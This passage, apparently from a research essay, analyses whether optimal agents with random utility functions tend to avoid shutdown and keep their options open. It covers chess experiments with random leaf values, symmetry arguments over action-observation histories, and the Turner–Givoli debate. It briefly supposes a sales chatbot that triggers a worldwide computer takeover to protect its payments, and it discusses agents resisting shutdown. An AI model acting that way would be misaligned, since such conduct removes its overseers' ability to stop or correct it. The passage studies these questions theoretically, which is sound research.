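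Beal and Smith (1994) replaced the scores with random numbers. The natural guess is that a program like this would play random moves at any depth. To test that, they needed a suitable opponent. A program that looks five moves ahead can see a forced checkmate that a purely random player would miss, and this would give it an advantage that has nothing to do with the random scores. So the opponent searched to the same depth and recognized the same checkmates, but it scored every unfinished position as zero and broke ties at random. Smith (2000), in *Temporal Difference Learning in Complex Domains*, gives the full results, with a draw counting as half a win:

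| Depth | Games | Won by random scores | Won by zero scores | Drawn | Score for random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 222 | 239 | 539 | 49.2% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 389 | 288 | 323 | 55.1% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 331 | 106 | 563 | 61.3% |
| 4 | 1,000 | 953 | 32 | 15 | 96.1% |
| 5 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Beal and Smith attribute the result to mobility, which in chess means having many legal moves available. If a move leads to a part of the game where the player has more options, the program draws more random numbers there, and their maximum is likely to be higher. The program therefore tends to choose moves that keep its options open. In chess, positions with more options also tend to be better, so the program wins more games. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Search with Random Leaf Values*, the programmer Robert Hyatt later named this the Beal effect.

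The random numbers helped even when the program had a real goal. In another experiment, both programs counted the pieces on each side and followed promising captures to their end, but one also added a random number too small to outweigh any difference in pieces. At depth 5, the program with the random numbers scored 97%, so arbitrary preferences among otherwise equally good positions were enough to produce the effect. A simpler version that didn't follow captures gave less regular results, with 82% at depth 4 and only 64% at depth 5.

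This looks much like the pixel example, where the best of many random utilities usually beats the best of a few. It is useful evidence that the mechanism can work in a game that nobody designed to illustrate it. But Beal and Smith inferred the role of mobility from the way minimax works and did not measure it in the games. Their programs also played extremely badly by ordinary standards. Every match was between two programs searching to the same depth, so the table doesn't show how a deep random search would do against a shallow one.

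An opponent also changes the counting. Suppose a program looks two moves ahead, and one of its moves leaves the opponent a single reply while another leaves two. The value of the first move is one random number, and the value of the second is the lower of two. The second move is worse whenever the lowest of the three numbers is one of its two, which happens two thirds of the time. So the program more often chooses the move with fewer possible outcomes, the reverse of what happened with Pac-Man. Levene and Fenner (1995) proved that searching two moves ahead favors restricting the opponent in this way, and that it produces stronger play than searching one move ahead if restricting the opponent is good.

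For deeper searches, Levene and Fenner's *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees* compares moves that differ in how much choice they leave each side. It assumes that after a given move, all positions at the same depth offer the same number of legal moves. The program is more likely to choose one move over another if the first never leaves the opponent more choice, never leaves the player less, and differs from the second in the choice it leaves at some depth. The theorem doesn't rank the many pairs of moves that don't meet this condition. Levene and Fenner found that searching deeper does not always make good moves more likely. An agent flipping pixels has no opponent, so extra histories can only help it.

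A random score is also a poor substitute for a goal. In Levene and Fenner's model, each score is drawn at random, so a program that searches again after every move may give the same position a high score on one turn and a low score on the next. The agent in the pixel example has one utility function for the whole run and can plan all 50 steps around it. The chess results therefore support the claim that random values favor branching, but they don't test an agent with a fixed, arbitrary goal.

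Beal (1994), in *An Answer*, expected to see the effect in "essentially all games that humans like to play", but thought Go might be an exception. The number of legal moves in Go is roughly the number of empty points, which shrinks steadily and is about the same for both players, so random scores alone might not favor any move. Beal thought the effect would return if the program also counted captured stones, but he had not run the experiment. Levene and Fenner's analysis points to the same basic problem, because minimax with random scores is equally likely to choose any position if they all offer the same number of moves.

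## Utility over action-observation histories makes the tendency vanish

In the pixel example, an agent that dies at the first step can still choose pixels for the remaining 49 steps. Its choices don't change the image, but an action-observation history (AOH) includes them. There are 10,000⁴⁹ = 10¹⁹⁶ possible sequences of these choices, the same number as after starting with pixel 2. So if utility is defined over AOHs instead of observation histories (OHs), the ratio between the sizes of the two option sets falls from 10¹⁹⁶:1 to 1:1.

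In the two-step example with the dark screen, the agent stays on or switches off, then presses left or right, so two AOHs are reachable after each first action. There are 4! = 24 ways to assign four different utilities to these four histories. The best first action depends only on which history gets the highest utility, and for each choice of that history, there are 3! = 6 ways to assign the other three utilities.

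| History with the highest utility | Variants | Optimal first action |
|---|---|---|
| off, left | 6 | off |
| off, right | 6 | off |
| on, left | 6 | on |
| on, right | 6 | on |

The screen and the buttons work as before, but a utility function can now value (off, left) and (off, right) differently. As a result, 12 variants favor staying on and 12 favor turning off, whereas two thirds favored staying on when utility was defined over observation histories.

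As with OHs, the histories that can't happen (here 32 of the 36 AOHs) don't affect the shares.

### Four premises and a swap

The general argument needs four premises. One is that the environment is deterministic, so each plan leads to one certain AOH. The observations add nothing that we couldn't work out from the actions, and on the reachable histories the utility function amounts to a function v of the actions alone:

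u(a₁o₁a₂o₂…) = v(a₁a₂…).

Another premise is that the same number of actions is available at every step, whatever the agent has done before. If there are k actions at each of T steps, then kᵀ⁻¹ sequences begin with any given first action. A dead or switched-off agent must therefore still have k buttons to press, even if they are connected to nothing. (The number of buttons could change from one step to the next, as long as it changed in the same way on every branch.)

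The argument also requires every action sequence to be a distinct outcome, so that a utility function can give each one its own number. Complete action-observation histories guarantee this because they contain the actions. Observation histories leave out the actions, so they can merge different sequences. In the pixel example, all 10¹⁹⁶ sequences that start with pixel 1 produce the same observation history.

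Finally, every permutation of the utilities must count as a variant, so a utility function that somebody might want counts the same as one that rewards a meaningless series of button presses.

Now take any two first actions, a and b. Let φ be the permutation that swaps each history starting with a for the history that starts with b and continues with the same later actions:

(a, a₂, …, a_T) ↔ (b, a₂, …, a_T).

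φ leaves all other reachable histories unchanged. In the screen example, it swaps (off, left) with (on, left) and (off, right) with (on, right). If (off, left) has utility 0.95, (off, right) 0.1, (on, left) 0.3 and (on, right) 0.7, the agent should switch off and press left. After the swap, it should stay on and press left.

In general, suppose that under u an optimal history begins with a and none begins with b. Under φ·u, an optimal history begins with b and none begins with a. Applying φ a second time recovers u, so each variant that favors a has its own partner that favors b, and the reverse is also true. The two groups must therefore be the same size:

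(number of variants that strictly favor a) = (number of variants that strictly favor b).

The scaling law leads to the same conclusion. Each option set contains a copy of the other, so neither action can be optimal for more of the utility functions in an orbit than the other. By contrast, the tendency that Turner and colleagues found for rewards over states depends on one option set containing a copy of the other but not vice versa.

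The four premises include nothing about what the actions do. Every deterministic environment with k actions and T steps has the same kᵀ action sequences, so the count is the same whether a button destroys the agent, starts a power station or does nothing, and therefore can't favor survival.

### Each first action gets an equal share

If there is a single best reachable history, symmetry makes each of the kᵀ reachable histories the best one in an equal share of the orbit. Since kᵀ⁻¹ of them begin with any given action, each first action is optimal for a share of

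kᵀ⁻¹ / kᵀ = 1/k.

In the pixel example, when utility is defined over action-observation histories, each pixel is the best start for exactly one variant in 10,000. This includes the pixel that kills the agent, which is the best start for only about one variant in 10²⁰⁰ when utility is defined over observation histories.

Ties change how often each first action is optimal, but they don't favor either action. If two of the four AOHs in the screen example share the highest utility, there are six ways to place the pair. One puts both after "off", one puts both after "on", and the other four put one after each, which leaves the agent indifferent. Each first action is therefore optimal in five of the six variants and strictly preferred in one.

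Since each action gets an equal share of the variants, the share that favors death depends on how many actions lead to it. In the pixel example, 9,999 variants in 10,000 avoid pixel 1 because there are 9,999 other pixels to start with. An agent that chose its first pixel at random would avoid pixel 1 just as often, so random choice is the right baseline for comparison.

The difference is clearer when death is possible at every step. Suppose an agent has ten buttons and 50 steps. One button kills it and turns the screen dark for good, and each of the others shows a different picture. If all the utilities over AOHs differ, the share of variants for which the agent should stay alive to the end is

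0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%,

which is also the chance of surviving 50 random presses. For utility over OHs, there are 9⁵⁰ histories in which the agent survives and only about an eighth as many in which it dies, because all the presses after death produce the same dark screen. The agent should then survive the whole run in about 8/9 of the variants (88.9%), and in most of the rest it should die only at the last step.

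These shares are also probabilities if the distribution over utility functions treats all outcomes alike, even if the utilities aren't uniform or independent. Tarsney proves a more general version for an agent that picks at random between equally good options. If some relabeling turns the set of lotteries available after one choice into the set available after another, the agent is equally likely to make either choice. When the outcomes are complete AOHs and the four premises hold, this result applies to every pair of first actions.

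### What "random twitching" means

With independent random utilities over AOHs, an optimal agent's behavior looks like random twitching. Each of the kᵀ possible action sequences is equally likely to be the best, so each of the k actions is equally likely to come next, whatever the agent has done so far. Someone who doesn't know the utility function can't predict the next press better than chance, even after watching the agent for 49 steps. The pixel-flipping agent with utility over OHs was nearly as unpredictable, but we could at least count on it to avoid pixel 1.

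The agent finds the sequence with the highest utility under its one utility function and carries it out without a mistake, so nothing it does is random. If there is only one best sequence, the agent would make the same presses on a second run from the same starting point, and anyone who knew the utility function could list them in advance. A wrong press would also lower the agent's utility considerably. If the utilities in the pixel example are uniform between 0 and 1, the best sequence has a utility of almost exactly 1, while a sequence that differs from it in a single press has a utility of only about 1/2 on average.

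The agent can twitch without being shortsighted. With utility over AOHs, it can plan all 50 steps and still show no tendency to keep options open, because every first action leaves it equally many histories to choose from. A shortsighted agent can lack the tendency because it ignores what its choice makes possible later. Turner and colleagues point out that an agent with a discount rate of 0, which cares only about its next reward, is equally likely to go left or right in their main example if the rewards are independent draws from one distribution.

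### Caring about some actions and caring about all of them

Tarsney briefly considers agents with preferences about their own actions, such as an aversion to seeking power, and seems to reach the opposite conclusion. He agrees that we couldn't be certain such an agent will choose the more powerful position, since its aversion might be arbitrarily strong. But he doubts that these preferences would change which choice is more likely. If we know nothing about the agent's basic preferences, it is as likely to be attracted to power-seeking as averse to it, so it might still choose more power on balance.

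I think the two conclusions are compatible, and the screen example shows why.

Suppose the three OHs have independent utilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and a coin flip decides whether staying on earns a bonus of 0.5 or a penalty of 0.5. Staying on is optimal with probability 23/24 given the bonus and 5/24 given the penalty. The average is 7/12, which is less than the original 2/3 but still more than half. If the bonus or penalty is 1 or more, it outweighs any difference in utility between the OHs, and the probability falls to exactly 1/2.

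This agent cares whether it switches off, but not which button it presses afterward. An arbitrary utility function over action-observation histories gives those later presses separate utilities, so switching off offers two chances at a high utility instead of one. The tendency disappears completely because the agent can care about every action, including those that do nothing, as much as about anything it observes.

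A thought experiment by Thorstad raises a similar issue for rewards over states. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the 2021 theorems imply that most reward functions favor entering it. Thorstad argues that defenders of the theorems then have two options. They can accept the result, in which case engineers could lure agents into harmless activities such as counting sheep. Or they can reply that a sophisticated agent would value all the dream states about equally, in which case it's no longer clear why we could learn anything about shutdown by counting states.

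A switched-off agent's idle button presses enlarge the option set of shutdown in much the same way. For most recognizable goals, the second reply seems right, since hardly anyone cares which disconnected button a switched-off agent presses. This gives us reason to doubt that an arbitrary utility function over AOHs resembles a realistic goal. But it also counts against the huge ratios for OHs, which depend on an agent caring about tiny differences between sequences of flickering pixels.

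### Utility functions that still require survival

A balanced orbit can consist entirely of utility functions with firm preferences. Suppose a utility function gives 1 to staying on and pressing right, and 0 to the other three AOHs. Its orbit has four members, two favoring each first action, but an agent with this function should always stay on. Similarly, in the pixel example, a utility function that gives 1 to every AOH in which the agent avoids the trap and 0 to the rest has a balanced orbit, but an agent with that function should always avoid the trap.

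Thorstad makes this point against the theorems about states, noting that an agent "maximizes her values and not involutions thereof". The objection also applies when utility functions over AOHs split equally between shutdown and survival, because knowing this gives us no reason to expect a particular agent to accept being switched off.

Some utility functions over AOHs ignore the actions altogether, and these favor survival as strongly as the corresponding functions over OHs do.

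Each of the four premises may fail. Branches may differ in their number of actions, because a record may end at shutdown. Different action sequences may count as the same outcome, because a record may leave out what the agent did. If the environment involves chance, the agent has to choose between lotteries, and there may be no relabeling that matches them. Finally, some permutations may not count, because the goals that people or training processes produce may include only some of the variants.

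## How the answer depends on which histories stay reachable

In a deterministic environment, we can find out whether most variants favor survival by counting. If all the utilities differ, the share of variants that favor a first action a is

N(a) / (N(a) + N(b) + …),

where N(a) is the number of distinguishable histories that remain reachable after a, and the sum covers every available first action. Two histories are distinguishable if the utility function can give them different values. Survival matters only through this number. If a dead agent can still bring about as many distinguishable histories as a living one, the tendency to survive disappears, and if it can bring about more, most variants favor death.

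The formula assumes that each history can be reached after only one first action. A "wait" button in the screen example would break this assumption. An agent that stays on could then wait, leaving its screen dark, and produce the same observation history (OH) as an agent that switched off. Staying on would be strictly better in two thirds of the variants and equally good in the rest, so no utility function over OHs would strictly favor switching off.

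### Two steps, six kinds of record

The table keeps the rules of the two-step screen example and changes only what the record contains.

| What the utility function grades | Histories after "off" | Histories after "on" | Share favoring "on" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OHs | 1 (dark, dark) | 2 (L or R) | 2/3 |
| OHs, with a light that shows the agent each press | 2 (left or right) | 2 (left or right) | 1/2 |
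| Action-observation histories (AOHs) of two full steps | 2 (left or right) | 2 (left or right) | 1/2 |
| AOHs that end at shutdown | 1 (off, then nothing) | 2 (left or right) | 2/3 |
| AOHs whose recorder fails at shutdown | 1 (off, then a gap) | 2 (left or right) | 2/3 |
| AOHs whose recorder works only while the agent is off | 2 (left or right) | 1 (on, then a gap) | 1/3 |

The light in the second row adds the agent's latest action to each observation, so OHs there contain the same information as AOHs. The contrast between the two kinds of history therefore depends on whether the history records idle presses in a form the utility function can value.

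In the fourth row, the run ends when the agent switches off. In the fifth, the agent keeps pressing buttons, but the recorder has lost power and nothing records which ones. The two situations are physically different but have the same count. Some permutations in the fourth row swap a short record with a longer one, which is allowed because the utility function assigns one number to each record, whatever its length.

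The last row describes an unusual machine, but it shows that the formula doesn't inherently favor staying on. The agent has more distinguishable histories after switching off than after staying on, so two thirds of the variants favor switching off.

Now suppose that the run has T steps, with k buttons available at each step after the first. If the record stops at shutdown, the numbers of histories are

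1 after "off" and kᵀ⁻¹ after "on".

The ratio is the same as for observation histories when each button press changes the screen differently while the agent is on. With ten buttons and 50 steps, 10⁴⁹ variants favor staying on for each one that favors switching off. If the recorder runs to the end, the ratio is 1 to 1.

A recorder with a backup battery falls between these cases. If it keeps working for m steps after shutdown, there are kᵐ histories after "off", and the ratio is kᵀ⁻¹⁻ᵐ to 1. With ten buttons and 50 steps, a battery that lasts 40 steps gives a ratio of a billion to 1. Even if the recorder misses only the final press, the ratio is 10 to 1 in favor of staying on. The tendency disappears only if the recorder records every press.

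### When survival is the fragile option

In all the examples so far in which the agent dies, staying alive is easy. Suppose instead that a robot has to cross a minefield in ten steps. At each step, the agent that controls it picks one of five squares, four of which contain mines.

If the agent can keep pressing buttons after an explosion, and the record includes those presses, there are

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625

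The robot has 9,765,625 possible action-observation histories (AOHs) and survives in only one of them. If all the AOHs have different utilities, only one in 9,765,625 variants of the utility function favors getting across. As with the ten-button agent, this is also the robot's chance of surviving if it chooses its actions at random.

Suppose utility is defined over OHs, and the robot's camera shows the next patch of ground after each safe step but goes blank permanently after an explosion. The picture can go blank at any of the ten steps or not at all, so there are eleven possible OHs. One variant in eleven favors survival, which is about 888,000 times the chance of surviving by acting at random, but most variants still favor dying at some point.

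They rarely favor dying at once, though. The safe first move leaves ten of the eleven OHs reachable, and a mine leaves one, so 10/11 of the variants favor the safe move. Among those, 9/10 favor the next safe move, then 8/9, and so on down to 1/2 at the last step. Multiplying these fractions gives

10/11 × 9/10 × 8/9 × … × 1/2 = 1/11.

An agent can keep its options open at nearly every step and still be unlikely to survive the whole run, because the option to die later counts like any other.

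The result changes when the robot has more safe squares to choose from at each step. The next table shows the share of variants that favor surviving all ten steps for different numbers of safe squares, assuming that each safe square gives the camera a different view.

| Safe squares out of five | OHs that go blank at death | AOHs that end at death | AOHs that continue after death |
|---|---|---|---|
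| 1 | 9.1% | 2.4% | 0.00001% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 25.0% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 66.7% | 50.0% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 10.7% |

AOHs that end at death favor survival less than OHs do because they record which mine the robot hit. With one safe square, the robot can die in four ways at each of ten steps, so there are 40 fatal histories and only one in which it survives. With four safe squares, there is only one mine at each step, so recording which mine the robot hit adds no histories and the two columns match.

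### What counts as a separate state

The answer depends on what the modeler chooses to record in the state. Ofer Givoli raised this issue in 2021, in an online exchange with Alexander Turner, first author of the 2021 theorems. Givoli imagined a student who blogs about everything they do, though nobody reads the blog. If the state includes the blog, different sequences of actions can never lead to the same state. The state diagram becomes a tree in which every branch splits equally often, and Givoli concluded that all states then have the same POWER when rewards are independent draws from one distribution. (In a finite tree, this is strictly true only of states equally far from the end.) An arbitrary modeling choice seemed to have removed the agent's reason to keep its options open.

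Turner replied that the choice of states isn't arbitrary once we know how the agent works. He argues in *MDPs are not subjective* that an agent receives observations and produces actions in a particular encoding, such as game screens and numbered moves, and that this encoding and the environment's dynamics determine which states exist. He therefore rejects as factually false the suggestion that, under the agent's encoding, the screen on which a red ghost has killed Pac-Man is secretly 5 googolplex different states (a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). He agrees that if it were true, most reward functions would favor dying immediately, because death would give the agent so many choices of where to end up.

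Adam Shimi objected that this only moves the subjective choice to the design of the encoding. Someone could describe Pac-Man with three states: the start, death by the red ghost, and surviving forever. Each move then leads to one final state, so exactly half of the variants favor survival if the two rewards differ. Shimi expected real designs to avoid both extremes, because a useful agent needs more detail than this but doesn't need details such as an unread blog. Turner answered that he was not claiming there is one correct architecture. He proposed considering each encoding a designer might use, asking which rewards would go with it, and then applying the theorems.

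This answers the objection about subjectivity, because anyone who inspects the finished machine can count its states. But it also means that two agents in the same physical world can have different tendencies because their designers encoded the world differently.

### A chatbot whose state is the transcript

Givoli continued the exchange in the comments on the same essay, titled there *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*. He described a sales chatbot whose state is all the text that it and the customer have written so far. The answer depends on whether this transcript includes messages the chatbot sends after the customer closes the browser window.

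Suppose the chatbot has six turns, with ten possible messages at each turn, and a rude first message makes the customer leave. If the transcript includes messages sent after the customer leaves, 10⁵ = 100,000 transcripts are reachable after either a rude or a polite opening. If the transcript ends when the customer leaves, only one is reachable after a rude opening, and 100,000 after a polite one. If we grade only the customer's replies, and the customer answers every later message with yes or no, at most 2⁵ = 32 sequences of replies are reachable after a polite opening, and one after a rude opening.

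Turner agreed that no behavior is useful for most goals in the version that keeps everything. Givoli responded that a sufficiently capable chatbot might still manipulate the customer and gain control of resources. Turner thought this response implicitly replaced the text model with a model of the real world, where resources exist and other people can interfere.

Givoli then had the state specify the location of every atom in an Earth-like world. The chatbot's text just appeared in that world, so there was no computer running the chatbot that could break down. If different sequences of messages always lead to different arrangements of atoms, the tree is as regular as before. Turner argued that this agent only writes one string after another, and that because events in the world can't increase or reduce its choices, it can "just freely steer through different trajectories".

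Givoli and Turner were partly answering different questions. Givoli considered one particular reward, the money the customer pays. An optimal chatbot with that reward might send a message that makes the customer start a process that takes over computers around the world, so that nobody can interrupt the payments. Turner asked why most reward functions would favor such a message. The regular tree shows that they don't, but this isn't evidence against Givoli's prediction about a chatbot rewarded with money. He went on to argue that reward functions with short descriptions should count for more, which would change the set of goals we are counting.

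### The action logger

Later in the exchange, Givoli extended the blog example to any environment, however complicated, with an added device that logs every action and affects nothing else. If the same number of actions is always available, the enlarged environment is again a regular tree. It seemed absurd to him that such a trivial addition could make instrumental convergence stop applying.

Turner accepted that the tendency disappears for unstructured goals over the enlarged states, but pointed out that the original goals behave as before. The screen example shows both. With a log attached, the two runs in which the agent switches off end in different states, because one log contains "left" and the other "right". If utility functions have to ignore the log, the count is the same as for OHs, and two thirds of the variants favor staying on. If they can value the two logs differently, the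 count is the same as for AOHs, and the variants split equally.

So installing the logger doesn't change any agent's incentives. An agent that wanted the screen to show R will still stay on and press right. But the collection of utility functions we count now includes many that depend on the log. I think this removes most of the paradox, though we still have to explain why one collection is a better guide to real agents than the other.

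Givoli also asked how a logger differs from a security camera in the robot's room. If the recorded video is part of the state, it seems to do the same job. Turner replied that the logger keeps recording the agent's choices even after the agent is destroyed. With a camera, nothing the robot might have chosen affects the video after its destruction, so the usual argument for avoiding death applies. In the two-step table, the camera as Turner describes it belongs in the row where the recorder fails at shutdown.

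This reply is convincing for an agent that has been destroyed. The formal setup gives every agent T choices, whatever happens to it, because it places the agent outside the environment. *Embedded Agency* (2019) identifies this separation as a standard assumption of traditional models, and contrasts the agents in those models with agents that are physical systems made of modifiable parts. If an explosion destroys the computer that makes the choices, there are no later choices to log. Givoli noticed this difficulty when he discussed the chatbot, which is why he made its text appear by magic.

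He responded to the camera argument by replacing death with confinement. Suppose the agent's computer is intact, but its robot body is stuck in a box and can't affect anything outside. If the box is a tiny part of the world, this is practically the same as being dead, yet the state still contains a trace of what the robot does.

Even a small box can leave many histories reachable. A complete log of 49 presses on ten buttons fits in 163 bits, or 21 bytes. If the box contains such a log, and the utility function can give different values to different logs, then confinement leaves 10⁴⁹ histories reachable, as many as freedom does.

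But an agent in a box doesn't always leave a complete trace of what it does. Suppose utility depends on the final state, and a robot can leave lasting marks only by setting on/off switches. A boxed robot can reach 20 switches, and a free one can reach those and 20 more. With enough time to set them all, the boxed robot has 2²⁰ possible final states and the free one has 2⁴⁰, about a million times as many. Confinement is harmless in a count of final states only if everything the agent does inside the box leaves a separate trace.

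Turner responded to the point about size by arguing that structure matters instead, because a logger neatly divides the state into a history of actions and everything else. Givoli replied that this division is unnecessary, and that it is enough if someone could, in principle, work out the complete history of actions from the state. Givoli's argument is stronger because it doesn't require a logger, a camera or a box, only physics that preserves enough information in the state to recover the actions.

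### Reversible physics and limited sensors

Suppose different state-action pairs always lead to different next states. We can then work backward from the final state to recover every earlier state and action, so each sequence of actions has its own final state. With k actions at each of T steps, every first action leaves the same number of final states reachable, kᵀ⁻¹. The tendency to favor keeping options open therefore disappears, even when utility can be any function of the final state.

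In some environments, the current state contains enough information to reconstruct the agent's past actions without a separate log. Givoli noted that deterministic, time-reversible environments have this property, except when two actions have exactly the same effect, because the state then can't show which one the agent took.

Being able to reconstruct the past from the current state is a stricter kind of reversibility than being able to undo actions. A living agent in the pixel example can undo any flip by flipping the same pixel again. But flipping pixel 2 and then pixel 3 gives the same image as flipping them in the opposite order, so we can't tell from the final image what the agent did. We could reconstruct the past only if the state kept a trace of every choice.

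A finite set of states can easily do this for a limited time but not forever, because the number of reachable states has to multiply by k at every step. Ten buttons and 50 steps require 10⁵⁰ final states, which 167 particles could provide if each had two possible positions. Givoli's Earth-like world has far more than enough.

The answer depends on how finely states are described. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal policies tend to avoid immediately breaking a vase, since breaking it strictly reduces the available options. A robot can break an intact vase later, but it can't repair a broken one. If the state records the exact position of every particle, and every later movement of the robot leaves its own trace, the robot can reach as many distinguishable states after breaking the vase as before, though most of them differ in ways nobody would notice.

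If the agent sees the complete state and the environment has this kind of reversibility, each observation contains enough information to recover the agent's actions. The result for action-observation histories (AOHs) therefore holds even if the utility function grades only what the agent observes.

Limited sensors can bring back the tendency to keep options open. If someone burns a letter, reversible physics implies that the exact state of the smoke, ash and heat still determines what the letter said. But two burned letters may look the same to a camera. Similarly, when a switched-off agent presses a disconnected button, it moves a few atoms in a way that depends on which button it pressed. A utility function over the positions of atoms can value those presses differently, but one over what the screen shows can't. The numbers of distinguishable histories in the screen example go from 2 and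 2 back to 1 and 2, and the ratio in the pixel example goes from 1:1 back to 10¹⁹⁶:1.

The tendency to keep options open requires the sensors to hide more after one choice than after the other. If the screen were broken and always stayed dark, all runs would produce the same observation history and the agent would be indifferent. If the agent could see the effects of only its first ten presses, whether it was on or off, the two option sets would shrink equally and the tendency would still be absent. It returns when being switched off keeps the agent from seeing the effects of its actions, as usually happens when a robot's camera stops working.

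Turner and colleagues explain that, in a deterministic world with discrete time steps, a measure called empowerment equals the logarithm of the number of sensor states an agent can reach after a chosen number of steps. They criticize it for missing some kinds of control. Empowerment is the same in two of their examples, even though the agent can choose an intermediate state and a later state independently in one, and the two choices are tied together in the other.

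The screen example has the same problem. In a run of eleven steps, an agent that stays on can make the last screen show L or R, so its empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. But it can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different OHs, which corresponds to 10 bits. Turner and colleagues suggest that one could adjust empowerment to cover whole trajectories. In a deterministic environment, an agent that maximized the logarithm of the number of reachable OHs would always choose the first action with the largest N(a), which is also the action that the most variants favor.

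## Chance and options that cannot be compared

When an environment involves chance, a plan leads to a lottery over histories, so counting the reachable histories no longer shows which choice most variants favor. For example, an agent that can pick either of two histories is better placed than one that has to accept a coin toss between them, even though both agents can reach the same two histories.

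A commenter raised this problem with Turner using a variation on the pixel example. Suppose a light flashes once after the first move. If the agent starts with pixel 1 and dies, the light is orange or purple with equal probability. If it starts with pixel 2, the light is red, green or blue with equal probability. With utility over observation histories (OHs), death leads to an even lottery over two histories, and every plan that starts with pixel 2 leads to an even lottery over three. Relabeling histories moves the probabilities around without changing their sizes, so it can't turn one kind of lottery into the other. Turner agreed that the theorems need the two option sets to be similar in this respect, and added that the theorems would prove far too much if they applied to every pair of option sets.

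If death had its own three-colored light, the probabilities would match. But Turner and Tadepalli also require the relabeling to leave the full option set unchanged, and this relabeling would change it. A living agent can plan a different continuation for each color, so one red history appears in a huge number of plans, combined with different green and blue histories. Swapping that red history with a death history turns most of those plans into lotteries that the agent can't bring about.

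The tendency to survive can persist even where the theorem doesn't apply. In the commenter's example, the agent can choose the best of 10¹⁹⁶ histories for each color that might follow pixel 2. Death can be strictly better only if one of its two histories beats all 10¹⁹⁶ histories for at least one color. There are six ways to pair a death history with a color, and for each pair, the death history beats all of that color's histories in at most one variant in 10¹⁹⁶ + 1. So in any orbit, death is strictly better than starting with pixel 2 in at most about six variants in 10¹⁹⁶.

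In smaller examples, a little noise can break the guarantee. Suppose that in the two-step example with the dark screen, with utility over OHs, the screen matches the button 99% of the time and shows the other letter 1% of the time. If the utilities are 10, 5 and 0, four of the six variants still favor staying on. If they are 10, 9.95 and 0, four of the six favor switching off. This is because when the dark history has utility 9.95, staying on has an expected utility of at most 9.9, so the agent prefers the dark history, which it can get with certainty.

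The probabilities barely move, however. If the screen matches the button with probability q (at least 1/2) and the utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, staying on is optimal with probability

q × 2/3 + (1 − q) × 1/3 = (1 + q)/3.

Here 2/3 and 1/3 are the average values of the higher and lower of two draws. The result is 66.7% for a perfect screen, 66.3% for one that works 99% of the time, and 50% for one that does not respond to the buttons.

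### A screen that ignores the buttons

Now let utility depend on action-observation histories (AOHs), and let the screen show L or R with equal probability whichever button the agent presses while it is on. Switching off still leaves two certain AOHs, one for each idle press. Staying on leaves four, because either letter can follow either press. Write x₁ and x₂ for the utilities of the histories after "off", y₁ and y₂ for those after staying on and pressing left, and y₃ and y₄ for those after staying on and pressing right. The two choices are worth

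off: max(x₁, x₂)

on: max((y₁ + y₂)/2, (y₃ + y₄)/2).

Neither option set contains a copy of the other, because no relabeling turns a certain history into a coin toss. To see what happens within particular orbits, suppose some of the six histories are worth 1 and the rest 0.

| Histories worth 1 | Placements | Off is better | On is better | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
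| 3 | 20 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 15 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

If only one history is valuable, staying on is better when that history is one of the four that can follow "on", because a half chance of getting it beats no chance. Switching off is better in the other two placements, so staying on is favored by two to one in this orbit. If two histories are valuable, staying on is better in the six placements that put both after "on". In the other nine, at least one valuable history follows "off", where the agent can get it for certain, while staying on offers at most a half chance. Switching off is therefore favored by three to two in this orbit, so neither choice is favored in every orbit.

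If the six utilities are independent and uniform, we can calculate an overall probability. The better of the two histories after "off" has a utility near m with density 2m. Switching off is optimal if both averages after "on" fall below that value. The probability that the average of two uniform draws is below m is

F(m) = 2m² for m ≤ 1/2, and F(m) = 1 − 2(1 − m)² for m ≥ 1/2.

Both averages are below m with probability F(m)², so

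P(off is better) = ∫₀¹ 2m F(m)² dm

= ∫₀^½ 8m⁵ dm + ∫_½¹ 2m [1 − 2(1 − m)²]² dm

= 1/48 + 137/240 = 71/120 ≈ 59%.

Switching off has the advantage because a coin toss averages the values of its possible outcomes, which pulls its value toward the middle. On average, the best certain history is worth 2/3, and the better coin toss is worth 37/60, or about 0.62.

Turner expected that randomness would not bring back any interesting instrumental convergence for utility over AOHs, although he noted that the theorems' usefulness would depend on the details. The table supports him in that neither choice wins every orbit. But the 59% figure already favors switching off, and the imbalance becomes extreme in longer runs. In a run of eleven steps where only the final screen is random, switching off leaves 2¹⁰ = 1,024 certain histories, while staying on leaves 1,024 coin tosses, each between two histories.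 With uniform utilities, the best certain history typically falls short of 1 by about a thousandth, and the best coin toss by about a fiftieth, because both of its histories must have high utility. Switching off is then optimal with a probability of about 99.6%.

That is strong convergence on shutdown, but it depends on the distribution. If exactly one history is worth anything, staying on is still favored two to one, because 2,048 of the 3,072 reachable histories come after staying on.

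### Gallow's three biases

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), also found that random desires favor certainty. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are represented by a function D that assigns a number to each possible world. A world is all of history in every region of space, as he explained in comments on an earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?* (2023). It therefore includes Sia's own actions, so no world can result from two different acts. Gallow calls a choice between such acts a grand-world decision. Desires of this kind can distinguish any two runs that a utility function over AOHs can distinguish, and many that it can't.

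Gallow calls Sia's desires "sampled randomly" if the values of different worlds are independent and distributed symmetrically around the same mean. He proves that Sia is then equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. If we subtract the mean from each world's value, the difference between the acts' expected utilities is a weighted sum of independent quantities that are symmetric around zero, so the difference is symmetric around zero too.

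This result covers two acts at a time, and Gallow points out that the act most likely to be best of several is a separate matter. For that he assumes that the value of every world comes from the same normal distribution. The expected utility of an act A then has a spread proportional to

‖P_A‖ = √(Σ P_A(W)²),

where P_A(W) is the probability of world W if Sia does A. This is 1 for a certain world, 0.71 for an even lottery over two worlds and 0.58 for one over three. An act with a wider spread is more likely to come out on top, and also more likely to come out last.

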